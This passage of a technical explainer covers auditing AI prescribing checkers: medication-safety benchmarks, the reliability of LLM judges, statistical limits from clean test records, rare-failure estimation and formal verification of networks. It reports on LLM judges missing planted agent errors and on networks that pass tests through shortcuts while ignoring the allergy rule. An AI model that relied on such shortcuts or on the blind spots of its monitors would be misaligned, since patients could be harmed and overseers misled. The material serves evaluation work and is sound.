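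An auditor could get realistic records from *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which has allergy details for nearly 170,000 admissions, taken from a US hospital's discharge summaries. Many reports of penicillin allergy are inaccurate, but the requirement still applies to them.

### An allergy near the top of a long record

Of these variations, the place of the allergy has produced the clearest published evidence of models missing allergies. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) contains 1,547 multiple-choice questions based on the records of 584 hospital patients. Each question gives the patient's history, including allergies, followed by everything since admission: test results, scans, procedures and earlier prescriptions. The model then selects every drug that is appropriate at that moment from a list of about seven. The correct options are the drugs the hospital's doctors prescribed.

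Language models from the GPT-5 series wrote the wrong options in three steps.

1. **Explain the real prescription.** For a patient with pneumonia, the explanation might be that the scan shows an infection, the patient is allergic to penicillin, and levofloxacin, an unrelated antibiotic, is therefore suitable.
2. **Break one step.** If the model ignores the allergy, co-amoxiclav becomes the natural choice, so it goes on the list as a wrong option.
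3. **Check the result.** The allergy must actually appear in the record, and the option must be tempting. Nitrofurantoin would fail this check because it does not treat pneumonia in anyone.

A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models. The table gives scores for some of them. F1 combines the precision and recall of a model's drug choices into a single score.

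| Model (scores from May 2026) | F1 | Questions with every option right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.1 | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.9 | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.7 | 40.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.6 | 36.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.3 | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.2 | 1.4% |
| Random choice | 31.3 | 1.1% |

These scores measure prescribing in general, and a model can do fairly well without using the allergy information. When Chen and colleagues removed the whole patient history from the questions, including allergies, GPT-5-Mini's F1 fell only from 71.3 to 62.9. High scores on medical exams don't guarantee that a model checks allergies either. GPT-4o scored over 89% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam.

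Chen and colleagues counted how often two of the models chose a drug on the patient's own allergy list. Gemini-3-Flash did this in 70 of the 1,547 questions (4.5%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 67 (4.3%). GPT-5.4, a stronger model, made the same mistake in one example when it prescribed enoxaparin, a form of heparin, to a patient with a recorded heparin allergy.

The 4.5% is a share of all the questions, but a model can make this mistake only when the list includes a drug the patient is allergic to. Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions had such a list, so we can't calculate the share of conflicts that the model missed. If there were 300, Gemini-3-Flash would have missed 23% of the conflicts.

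They then asked the same 137 questions again, adding only a word-for-word copy of the allergy list at the end, just before the answer. Gemini-3-Flash now avoided every drug on the list in 59 of its 70 cases, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 58 of its 67. In total, the repetition removed 117 of the 137 errors, or 85%.

This suggests that the models knew enough to act on the allergy but overlooked it. Repeating the allergy list next to the question helped, although it added no new information. The repetition would not have helped a model that didn't know co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin, but it should help one that knew this and had failed to use a line from the start of a long record. Chen and colleagues print an invented example in which the penicillin allergy is on the fourth line, between the hospital service and the patient's race, and three days of laboratory results separate it from the question.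 The median question is about 3,100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the longest exceeds 100,000.

Repeating the list may also have hinted that the question was about allergies and made the models more cautious in general. Chen and colleagues report only whether the models dropped the conflicting drug, not whether they also dropped suitable ones. An auditor could check this by repeating the list in questions without a conflict and counting how many harmless drugs the model now rejects. A more cautious model would still have to know which drug to drop, so a hint would not change the conclusion about the models' knowledge.

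Developers can easily make this improvement, since any prescribing system can put the allergy list last. The model still does not meet the requirement, because 20 of the 137 errors remained.

### An allergy mentioned months ago

A chatbot that advises a patient over many months stores notes from past conversations and retrieves a few of them for each new question, so the patient's allergy may not be in the model's input. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such systems retrieve the important notes. It simulates about 100 conversations over a year for each of 20 patients with chronic diseases, and plants "trap events" at the start. These are facts about the patient, such as an allergy, a drug to avoid or a tight budget, that should change the answer to a much later question.

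One of these patients has diabetes and a recorded allergy to sulfonamides. A later question is whether to use glimepiride, a diabetes drug chemically related to sulfonamides. The model should recall the allergy and consider whether it matters for glimepiride, because a sulfonamide allergy does not automatically rule out every related drug. The test therefore also detects a model that recalls the allergy but rejects every related drug.

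Each memory system answers questions after every ten conversations, using only what it has stored by then. A harder version of the test adds about 200 distracting conversations per patient, some about relatives' illnesses. Wang and colleagues ran a dozen memory systems on GPT-5.1. The best, Letta, correctly answered 52.9% of the open questions that depended on facts about the patient, and 49.5% when the distracting conversations were added. Letta keeps the most important facts permanently in the model's input, much as Chen and colleagues did when they repeated the allergy list.

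A separate check of Letta used 87 safety-critical questions about five of the patients. Letta answered 60 correctly (69%), including 8 of the 12 that tested whether it would miss a contraindication. These questions cover dosage, emergencies and over-the-counter medicines as well as allergies, so the results do not give a miss rate for allergies alone.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures of three memory systems by cause. In about 40% of them, the fact was missing from the notes the system retrieved. In about 18%, the answer left out a relevant fact about the patient, which the system may or may not have retrieved. An auditor who finds a missed allergy can distinguish these causes by pasting the allergy into the input and asking again. If the answer is now right, the auditor can check whether the system retrieved the allergy the first time. If it did, better retrieval will not fix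 the problem.

### The right alarm for the wrong reason

A model can also stop the right order for a reason unrelated to the allergy. It might stop co-amoxiclav because the dose looks too high for the patient's kidneys. An auditor who records only "stop" or "release" will count this as a success, but the model may release the same drug at a lower dose.

A study of real patients shows how much raising an alarm can differ from being right. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, review the coded records of patients in north-west England. They chose 300 patients from a database of over two million adults. Of these, 100 had met a standard warning sign for unsafe prescribing, 100 were similar patients without such a sign, and 100 came from the rest of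 the population without one, half of whom the model had flagged. They excluded 23 patients for poor data, and an experienced clinician judged the model's findings for each of the remaining 277.

The model raised an alarm for every patient who had a problem, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 98.2% to 100%). It raised no alarm for 83.1% of patients without a problem. But it identified every issue and proposed the right intervention in only 46.9% of patients. Most failures came from misapplying knowledge to the patient's situation, such as following standard guidelines without adjusting them to the individual. These failures outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

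The task was medication safety in general, which requires far more judgement than comparing a drug with an allergy list. Even the right answers were hard to determine. Normand and colleagues first considered taking them from past medication reviews, but doctors had changed the medication about as often after reviews that recorded no issue (30.2%) as after those that recorded one (30.8%). An auditor who writes prescriptions that conflict with a patient's allergy already knows the right answer.

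The auditor can ask the model why it stopped an order and count the stop as correct only if the model cites the allergy. Since the stated reason may not be what produced the answer, it is safer to also test an order where the allergy is the only reason to stop. For example, if the model stops a normal dose of co-amoxiclav for a penicillin-allergic patient with healthy kidneys, the dose cannot explain the stop.

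### Language models as markers

Experts take a long time to read free-text answers, so researchers often have another language model grade them. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested such judges in November 2026 by giving them clinical errors she had planted.

The errors concern agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by sending commands to other software. Here they looked up results and placed orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, made 416 copies with one error in each, and made another 60 copies with harmless changes, such as listing the same details in a different order. Six models with freely downloadable weights then judged every run separately. The measure was

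Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged)

A judge that flags everything gets a Δ of 0, as does one that flags nothing. The same measure suits an allergy checker. If the checker stops 90% of the conflicting orders and 60% of the harmless orders paired with them, its Δ is only 0.30.

What the judges could see made a large difference. These are the averages when the instructions told them to check each step, for errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged:

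| What the judge saw | Δ | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's commands | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

A judge that is given only the final answer cannot detect a skipped step. In 38 of the faulty runs, an agent placed an order without first looking up the laboratory result on which the order depended. The benchmark's grading program accepted all 38. None of the eight types of error was an allergy conflict, but an agent that orders a drug without checking the allergy list makes the same kind of mistake. If the patient happens not to be allergic to the drug, the order looks correct, so the auditor needs a log of what the agent looked up.

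The judges also made mistakes when they had all the information. MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. The hardest errors to catch were values that the agent reported incorrectly. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record.

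A rule-based checker written in ordinary code found all 38 skipped laboratory checks but none of the 60 wrong codes for a test, drug or referral. A majority vote of the language-model judges caught all the wrong codes and 95% of the skipped checks. Together, the checker and the majority vote caught 97% of the 416 errors. But errors are much rarer in practice than in this test. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

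Stronger judges may do better, but an auditor still has to check how researchers validated them. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed on clinical safety in 99% of 1,200 simulated patient conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 in 98% and Qwen3-Next-80B in 56%. The judges were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also scored their own conversations, but without labels showing which model had produced each one. Across the six scales, the judges' scores came within one point of clinicians' scores in 79% to 93% of the conversations that both had scored. Scores run from 1 to 5 and a 3 is a pass, so a conversation that the judges passed with a 3 and the clinicians failed with a 2 counts as agreement. The safety score also combines contraindications with matters such as offering a crisis hotline, so the 99% does not measure how often GPT-5.5 caught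 allergies.

None of these tests includes the models released in autumn 2026. Newer models will probably overlook fewer allergies, because scores on RxEval rose with each generation. The auditor still has to test the hospital's own model.

If the model must answer either STOP or RELEASE for each of the 216 co-amoxiclav orders, the auditor doesn't need a judge, because a few lines of code can compare each answer with the correct one. A judge becomes useful when a model drafts whole prescriptions or advises patients in its own words. The auditor should then give the judge the allergy list and the agent's log as well as the draft.

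## What a clean test record proves about "never"

If a hospital's model stops all 3,000 conflicting orders in an auditor's test, that doesn't prove it never misses a conflict. A model that misses one in 5,000 would pass the same test more than half the time. If certain assumptions hold, a clean record gives an upper limit on the miss rate, but that limit is always above zero.

### Three divided by the number of tests

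Let p be the probability that the model misses the conflict in an order drawn at random from all the hospital's conflicting orders. It handles one such order correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the miss rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so this value is the 95% upper limit. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n. The last column below applies this limit to a hospital with 10,000 conflicting orders a year.

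| Conflicting orders tested, no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Misses a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1 every ten years |

The model may never miss a conflict, but after 3,000 clean cases the auditor can't rule out ten misses a year. An auditor who wants 99% confidence has to use 4.6/n instead of 3/n. Only orders that conflict with an allergy count towards n, because harmless orders test for false alarms.

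The acceptable limit depends on the job. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that accepts a customer-support chatbot if the 95% limit on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. That takes 119 clean conversations. An allergy check that may miss at most one conflict in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean cases.

### What the formula assumes

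The limit applies to the hospital only if the test cases are a random sample of the conflicts that occur there. The tiny network from the section on traceability misses every conflict for patients aged 75 or over. If all 3,000 test patients were under 75, it would get a perfect score and a limit of 0.1%. In a hospital where 30% of conflicting orders are for patients aged 75 or over, the network would miss 3,000 conflicts a year.

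Moving a model between hospitals can cause the same problem. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training tends to reduce errors on common cases by allowing more on rare ones. Error rates then rise where those rare cases are more common, for example when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is moved to a veterans' hospital.

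A test set full of difficult cases isn't a random sample either. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which should favour difficult cases, from testing to estimate how often the system will fail in use. The number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

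The test cases must also be independent. The previous section gave 72 versions of one conflicting order. An auditor who did this for 42 orders would have 3,024 cases. But if the model treats all versions of an order alike, those cases provide only 42 separate pieces of evidence, and the limit is 6.9%, not 0.1%. Asking about the same order repeatedly doesn't add new orders to the sample either.

### Shortcuts that more tests cannot reveal

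A network can pass any number of tests if the test cases have the wrong pattern. Suppose a model must enforce two rules: no order may conflict with a recorded allergy, and no dose may exceed the maximum. Whoever wrote the test put both errors into every bad order. A network that looks only at the dose would give these answers:

| Order | In the test? | Correct answer | Network that ignores allergies |
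|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks both rules | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Breaks neither rule | Yes | Release | Release |
| Breaks only the allergy rule | No | Stop | Release (miss) |

The network gets a perfect score whether the test has 3,000 cases or 300,000. The calculated limit is correct for orders that break both rules, but the network misses every order that breaks only the allergy rule.

If the training data have the same pattern, the dose alone predicts every label, so training does not push the network to learn the allergy rule. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) deliberately trained radiotherapy networks with such shortcuts. They point out that tests drawn from the same cases as the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

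The previous section's remedy, testing an order in which the allergy is the only reason to stop, would expose this network. But a network can rely on anything that accompanies the right answer, not only on another written rule. The National Academies report describes a system that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. If an auditor took conflicting orders from incident reports, the orders might all contain a pharmacist's query, and the network might respond to the query instead of the allergy. To detect this, the auditor would have to think of removing the query.

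### Why an update restarts the count

Retraining can change the network's answer for any order, so the auditor has to start again from n = 0 after every update, including one that repairs a single miss. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable it could make the software. Only a long run without failures after the repair can restore confidence.

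A history of successful updates gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, and nothing else is known about it, the next attempt will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten successive versions of a model met the requirement, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing it.

Zhao's list of updates to a language model includes changes to its weights, its standing instructions, its settings for choosing words, the documents it retrieves, and the filters around it. The evidence can also go out of date when the model stays the same but the orders change, for example when the hospital starts buying a new brand of co-amoxiclav.

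Earlier results still apply if the weights and all these settings are identical and the hospital's orders are still similar. They also apply if the only change is in ordinary code that affects neither the model's input nor its answer, such as the code that sets the warning's colour. After any other change, the auditor can keep the test cases but not the results. Rerunning the cases takes little work because the right answers are already known, but the cases no longer count as fresh evidence if the developers trained on them or used them to choose between versions.

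Past cases from real use are especially valuable for this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays earlier conversations through a new model before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, the replay correctly predicted whether a type of bad behaviour would rise or fall in 92% of cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A hospital could replay a year's orders in the same way, but even if the new model caught all 10,000 conflicts, the limit would still be 0.03%, or three misses a year.

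### The 1993 arguments against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this target fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait over a million years on average for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

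Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected two ways of reducing the amount of testing. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing the first faults cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. But if the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target only after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years.

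The other is to let several separately written programs vote. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before.

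According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone with no other information should give software that has run without failure an even chance of failing within a further period of the same length. After 3,000 conflicts with no misses, the first miss is as likely as not to come within the next 3,000, which is less than four months at the hospital with 10,000 a year. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar products, raises confidence only modestly. Designers can avoid needing such reliable software by adding separate protection. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry took this approach, assuming that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands.

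These arguments apply only partly to allergy checking. A flight-control program processes ten or more inputs a second, whereas the hospital has about one conflicting order an hour. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for systems that run slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests. At a tenth of a second per order, 300,000 tests take just over eight hours on one machine. Ten seconds per order is more realistic for a language model that reasons before answering, and at that speed the tests take 35 days.

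The main difficulty is finding 300,000 realistic conflicts, which this hospital would take 30 years to produce. An auditor can generate artificial orders, but the limit then applies to the hospital only if the generator reproduces the hospital's mix of orders. The answer key must also be right. If the auditor derives it from a product table that lacks a new brand of co-amoxiclav, the key will mark a missed conflict as correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same general point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisited their earlier paper after about 20 years. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts had moved to the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. They also denied the common claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software.

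### Estimating misses too rare to count

Researchers have since found ways to learn more from each test. **If misses are concentrated in one kind of order, the auditor can test that kind more heavily, then weight the results by how common it is.** Suppose brand-name combination products make up 1% of conflicting orders. The auditor draws 1,500 of 3,000 test cases from this group and finds 30 misses, all of them in this group. The group's miss rate is 30/1,500, or 2%, so it adds 2% × 1% = 0.02% to the overall rate. A random sample of 3,000 would have contained about 30 such orders and probably no misses.

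*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such groups, using school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Focusing on the difficult inputs gave an equally precise estimate with as few as 1/156 of the runs, although the reduction was usually much smaller. On another problem, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

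This helps the auditor measure misses that exist, but it doesn't help much with a clean record. If all 3,000 tests in the example had been clean, only 1,500 would have covered the other 99% of orders. The limit for those orders would be 0.2%, twice what a random sample would have given. The search can also overlook the dangerous inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest failures, the search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero.

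**An adaptive search approaches failure in stages and estimates how often it occurs.** Suppose an allergy network scores each order and misses a conflict when the score is 0.5 or lower. The auditor finds that 10% of conflicting orders score below 0.9, then searches among those and finds that 10% of them score below 0.75. Of these, 10% score below 0.6, and 5% of that last group are misses. Multiplying the shares gives a miss rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000, although no stage involved an event rarer than 1 in 20.

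In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find prompts that cause extremely long answers. It took as few as 200 runs and required only black-box access. Unlike an ordinary search for failures, it estimates how common such prompts are. But they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are not rates for real use. The method also needs a graded measure, so it wouldn't work on a checker that returns only STOP or RELEASE.

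**Extrapolation predicts failures too rare to appear in the test.** A language model that picks its words partly at random fails on each prompt with some probability p, which varies by prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured p for a few hundred prompts and converted it into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones, and the researchers tried the method on at most a thousandfold increase in prompts.

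*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates by extrapolating from a deliberately worsened model. The researchers compare a model before and after extra training meant to suppress a failure, then reverse and exaggerate the change until the failure is common. In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. They measure the worsened model's failure rate and how fast it changes, then follow the trend back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled answers, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. It requires both versions of the model and their probabilities for every possible next token. Developers have these, but a hospital that rents a commercial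 model usually doesn't.

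## Proving the rule for every input, or building it into the network

Formal verification can prove that a network never misses a conflict, which testing cannot do, however many tests the network passes. A verifier is a program that reads a network's weights and either proves that a rule holds for every input in a stated range or finds an input that breaks it. The auditor needs white-box access, meaning access to the weights as well as the inputs and outputs, and a specification, which is a requirement precise enough for a program to check whether an output satisfies it.

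Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives such rules a form that amounts to this:

For every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))

P is a condition on the input x, N(x) is the network's output, and Q is a condition on that output. For an allergy checker, P could be "the order contains an ingredient forbidden to this patient" and Q could be "the answer is stop".

### A proof for the tiny network

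The tiny network from the section on traceability computes h = max(0, 0.9a + 1.1d − 0.4s − 1.2) from the allergy a, the drug d and the age s, and the software alerts when h exceeds 0.5. For patients aged 0 to 110, the rule is:

For every s from 0 to 1.1: a = 1 and d = 1 ⇒ h > 0.5

With a = d = 1, the sum inside the brackets is 0.8 − 0.4s. It never falls below 0.36 over this range of ages, so h equals the sum, and the rule fails from the age of 75. A verifier finds this failure without any test patients by calculating the lowest value h can take over the range, and it returns a failing age, such as 80. If the auditor restricts the range to patients aged 74 or under, the lowest value is 0.504 and the same calculation proves the rule.

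The rule against false alarms is even easier to prove. The sum is negative at every age unless a and d are both 1, so the network never raises a false alarm.

An auditor can also use a verifier to prove that changing only the patient's age never changes the answer. This rule compares two runs of the network, and Wurm handles such rules by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one. A counterexample is then a pair of patients who differ only in age, such as one aged 40 and one aged 80. VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing specifications, has supported rules about several runs since version 2.0 came out in 2026. Such a proof would cover every possible pair of ages instead of only those in the auditor's test set, but somebody still has to specify that age should not matter.

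Retraining the network invalidates both a proof and a test record. The auditor has to restart the test count from zero, but can replace the proof by running the verifier again on the new weights, and the new proof is as strong as the old one.

### Case-splitting and bound propagation

Verifiers mostly combine two methods. A second unit in the tiny network is enough to compare them. Suppose the developers repair the fault by adding

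g = max(0, s − 0.5)

and the software now alerts when y = h + 0.4g exceeds 0.5. The new unit makes up for what age takes away, and y never falls below 0.6 for an allergic patient who is ordered a penicillin.

**Exact case-splitting** relies on each unit being either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its sum. Once the verifier fixes every unit's state, the network reduces to one linear formula. Here h is always on. If g is off, the patient is 50 or younger and y = 0.8 − 0.4s, which is at least 0.6. If g is on, y = 0.8 − 0.4s + 0.4(s − 0.5), which is exactly 0.6. Both cases pass, so the rule holds. The drawback is that the number of cases can double with every unit, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

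**Bound propagation** avoids the cases by calculating the lowest and highest values each unit could take and passing these limits to the next layer. For the repaired network, h lies between 0.36 and 0.8 and g between 0 and 0.6, so y is at least 0.36. That is below 0.5, so the method can't determine whether the rule holds. The estimate is too low because it combines h for a patient aged 110 with g for a patient under 50.

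A better version called CROWN keeps a formula in s for each limit instead of a single number. The output of g is never less than s − 0.5, so y is never less than 0.8 − 0.4s + 0.4(s − 0.5). The age cancels out, leaving 0.6, which proves the rule without any splitting. The choice of formula matters, because g is also never less than 0, and using that limit gives 0.36 again. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the formulas that give the tightest limits (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

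| Method | Lowest y it can guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.36 | Unknown |
| Formula using g ≥ 0 | 0.36 | Unknown |
| Formula using g ≥ s − 0.5 | 0.6 | Rule holds |
| Exact case-splitting | 0.6 | Rule holds |

Bound propagation never certifies a false rule, but it may fail to certify a true one, which makes it incomplete. The limits it computes can be much looser in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin substituted intervals for some of CROWN's formulas, the limits moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, says that loose limits lead to "stupid mistakes" but that the approach works well in practice.

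A complete method always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. The usual one, branch and bound, calculates limits first. It splits a unit into its two cases only where the limits are too loose, then repeats the process within each case. At worst, it still has to check exponentially many cases.

### How hard the problem is

The exponential worst case is probably unavoidable. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, finding a counterexample was proved NP-complete in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Wurm proved the matching result that confirming a rule of the form P ⇒ Q has no counterexample is co-NP-complete. He showed how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard kind into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution.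 A fast way to verify that the output stays below 1 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Wurm also showed that deciding whether a network could obey all the rules in a set is co-NP-hard, which makes it at least as difficult as checking one rule. A hospital could easily write contradictory rules, such as "stop every conflicting order" and "release every emergency order", which clash when a doctor orders co-amoxiclav for an allergic patient in an emergency. He also proved that no finite list of P ⇒ Q rules can completely specify a network's behaviour unless the network gives the same output for every input. A network that provably satisfies every rule on an auditor's list can still behave unexpectedly where the rules allow more than one output.

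These results concern the hardest cases, and verifiers do much better on typical ones. The best measure of what verifiers can handle is their yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on networks of very different sizes.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | What the verifier must prove |
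|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences, some of them medical queries | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the right class |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Rules over ranges of five flight measurements |
| ViT | Recognises images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image do not change the answer |
| Collins RUL | Predicts when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | Several kinds of rule, some of them if-then rules |
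| VGGNet16 | Recognises images | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the answer |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Most time limits ranged from seconds to minutes.

The state of the art is further from verifying a medical checker than VGGNet16's 138 million parameters suggest. Each VGGNet16 problem concerns variations of one picture, whereas the allergy rule has to hold for every patient and every order. In the cersyve benchmark, the rules must hold throughout the permitted range of inputs, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. ACAS Xu is the closest match to a coded allergy checker, because its rules cover whole ranges of meaningful quantities.

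An auditor also has to trust the verifier, a complicated program with its own bugs. NeuralSAT came fourth in the competition, yet 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although Claude Code wrote it over about two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a verdict that the rule holds usually means trusting the tool. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

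### Ideal numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round after almost every operation. For a patient aged exactly 75, the original tiny network gives h = 0.5 in exact arithmetic, so there is no alert. Two correct implementations of the same formula, both using standard 64-bit numbers, can disagree about this patient. One that calculates 0.9 + 1.1 − 0.4 × 0.75 − 1.2 from left to right also gets 0.5. One that starts from −1.2, adds 0.9 and 1.1, and then subtracts 0.4 × 0.75 gets 0.5000000000000001, and the alert fires.

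Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of such differences. Earlier editions had accepted counterexamples that missed the stated range by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample had to lie strictly within the range, and the organisers ran every one in a fixed version of the same software. They say this makes borderline results repeatable but concede that it can't provide a verdict that holds for all software.

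The simplest protection against rounding error is to prove a margin. If the auditor proves that h is at least 0.51 for every conflicting order, a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place can't cancel the alert. Rounding the weights causes much larger errors, so a proof, like a test result, applies only to the version of the network that the verifier checked.

### Why language models resist proof

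The first obstacle is size. To make the two transformers in the ViT benchmark verifiable, its designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The resulting networks classify about 60% of the images correctly, and even a small language model is more than ten thousand times larger. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims at models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2 (2019), and each of its certificates covers a bounded neighbourhood of one input. Memory also limits verifiers. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, verifying a single wide layer with 4 GB of weights took almost 27 GB of memory.

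The second obstacle is that the condition P needs an exact description, which faster computers would not provide. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof about all texts is feasible only if a formal pattern or logical formula describes the set of texts. If the set is "every text up to a certain length", a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. The median RxEval question is about 3,100 tokens long, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of that length has more than 14,500 digits.

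No such formula exists for "every record that mentions a penicillin allergy". The set should include "hives after Augmentin" and "amox – rash as a child". It should exclude "mother allergic to penicillin", and the hospital would have to decide whether to include "penicillin allergy, tolerated amoxicillin last year". A program that sorted all of these correctly would already have done the hardest part of the checker's job.

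The safeNLP benchmark avoids the problem by verifying a much smaller network. It takes a sentence, generates rewordings that preserve its meaning, and uses a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers. It then draws the smallest box that contains all the versions, and the verifier checks that a small network gives every point in the box the right class. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A doctor's wording could also land outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

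NVIDIA's *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* applies a similar approach to images. A generative model, which produces artificial pictures, translates a range such as "faces turned by up to a given angle" into a range of numbers that a verifier can use. NVIDIA acknowledges that the approach is only as interpretable as the generative model. A version for clinic letters would prove the rule only for letters its generator can write.

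A checker with coded inputs avoids both obstacles. If the network received one of 5,000 drug codes and one of 200 allergy codes, there would be a million possible inputs. A computer could run the network on all of them, which would be a complete proof. But the auditor would need the right answer for each pair, and a table of those answers could replace the network.

### Output layers that enforce a rule

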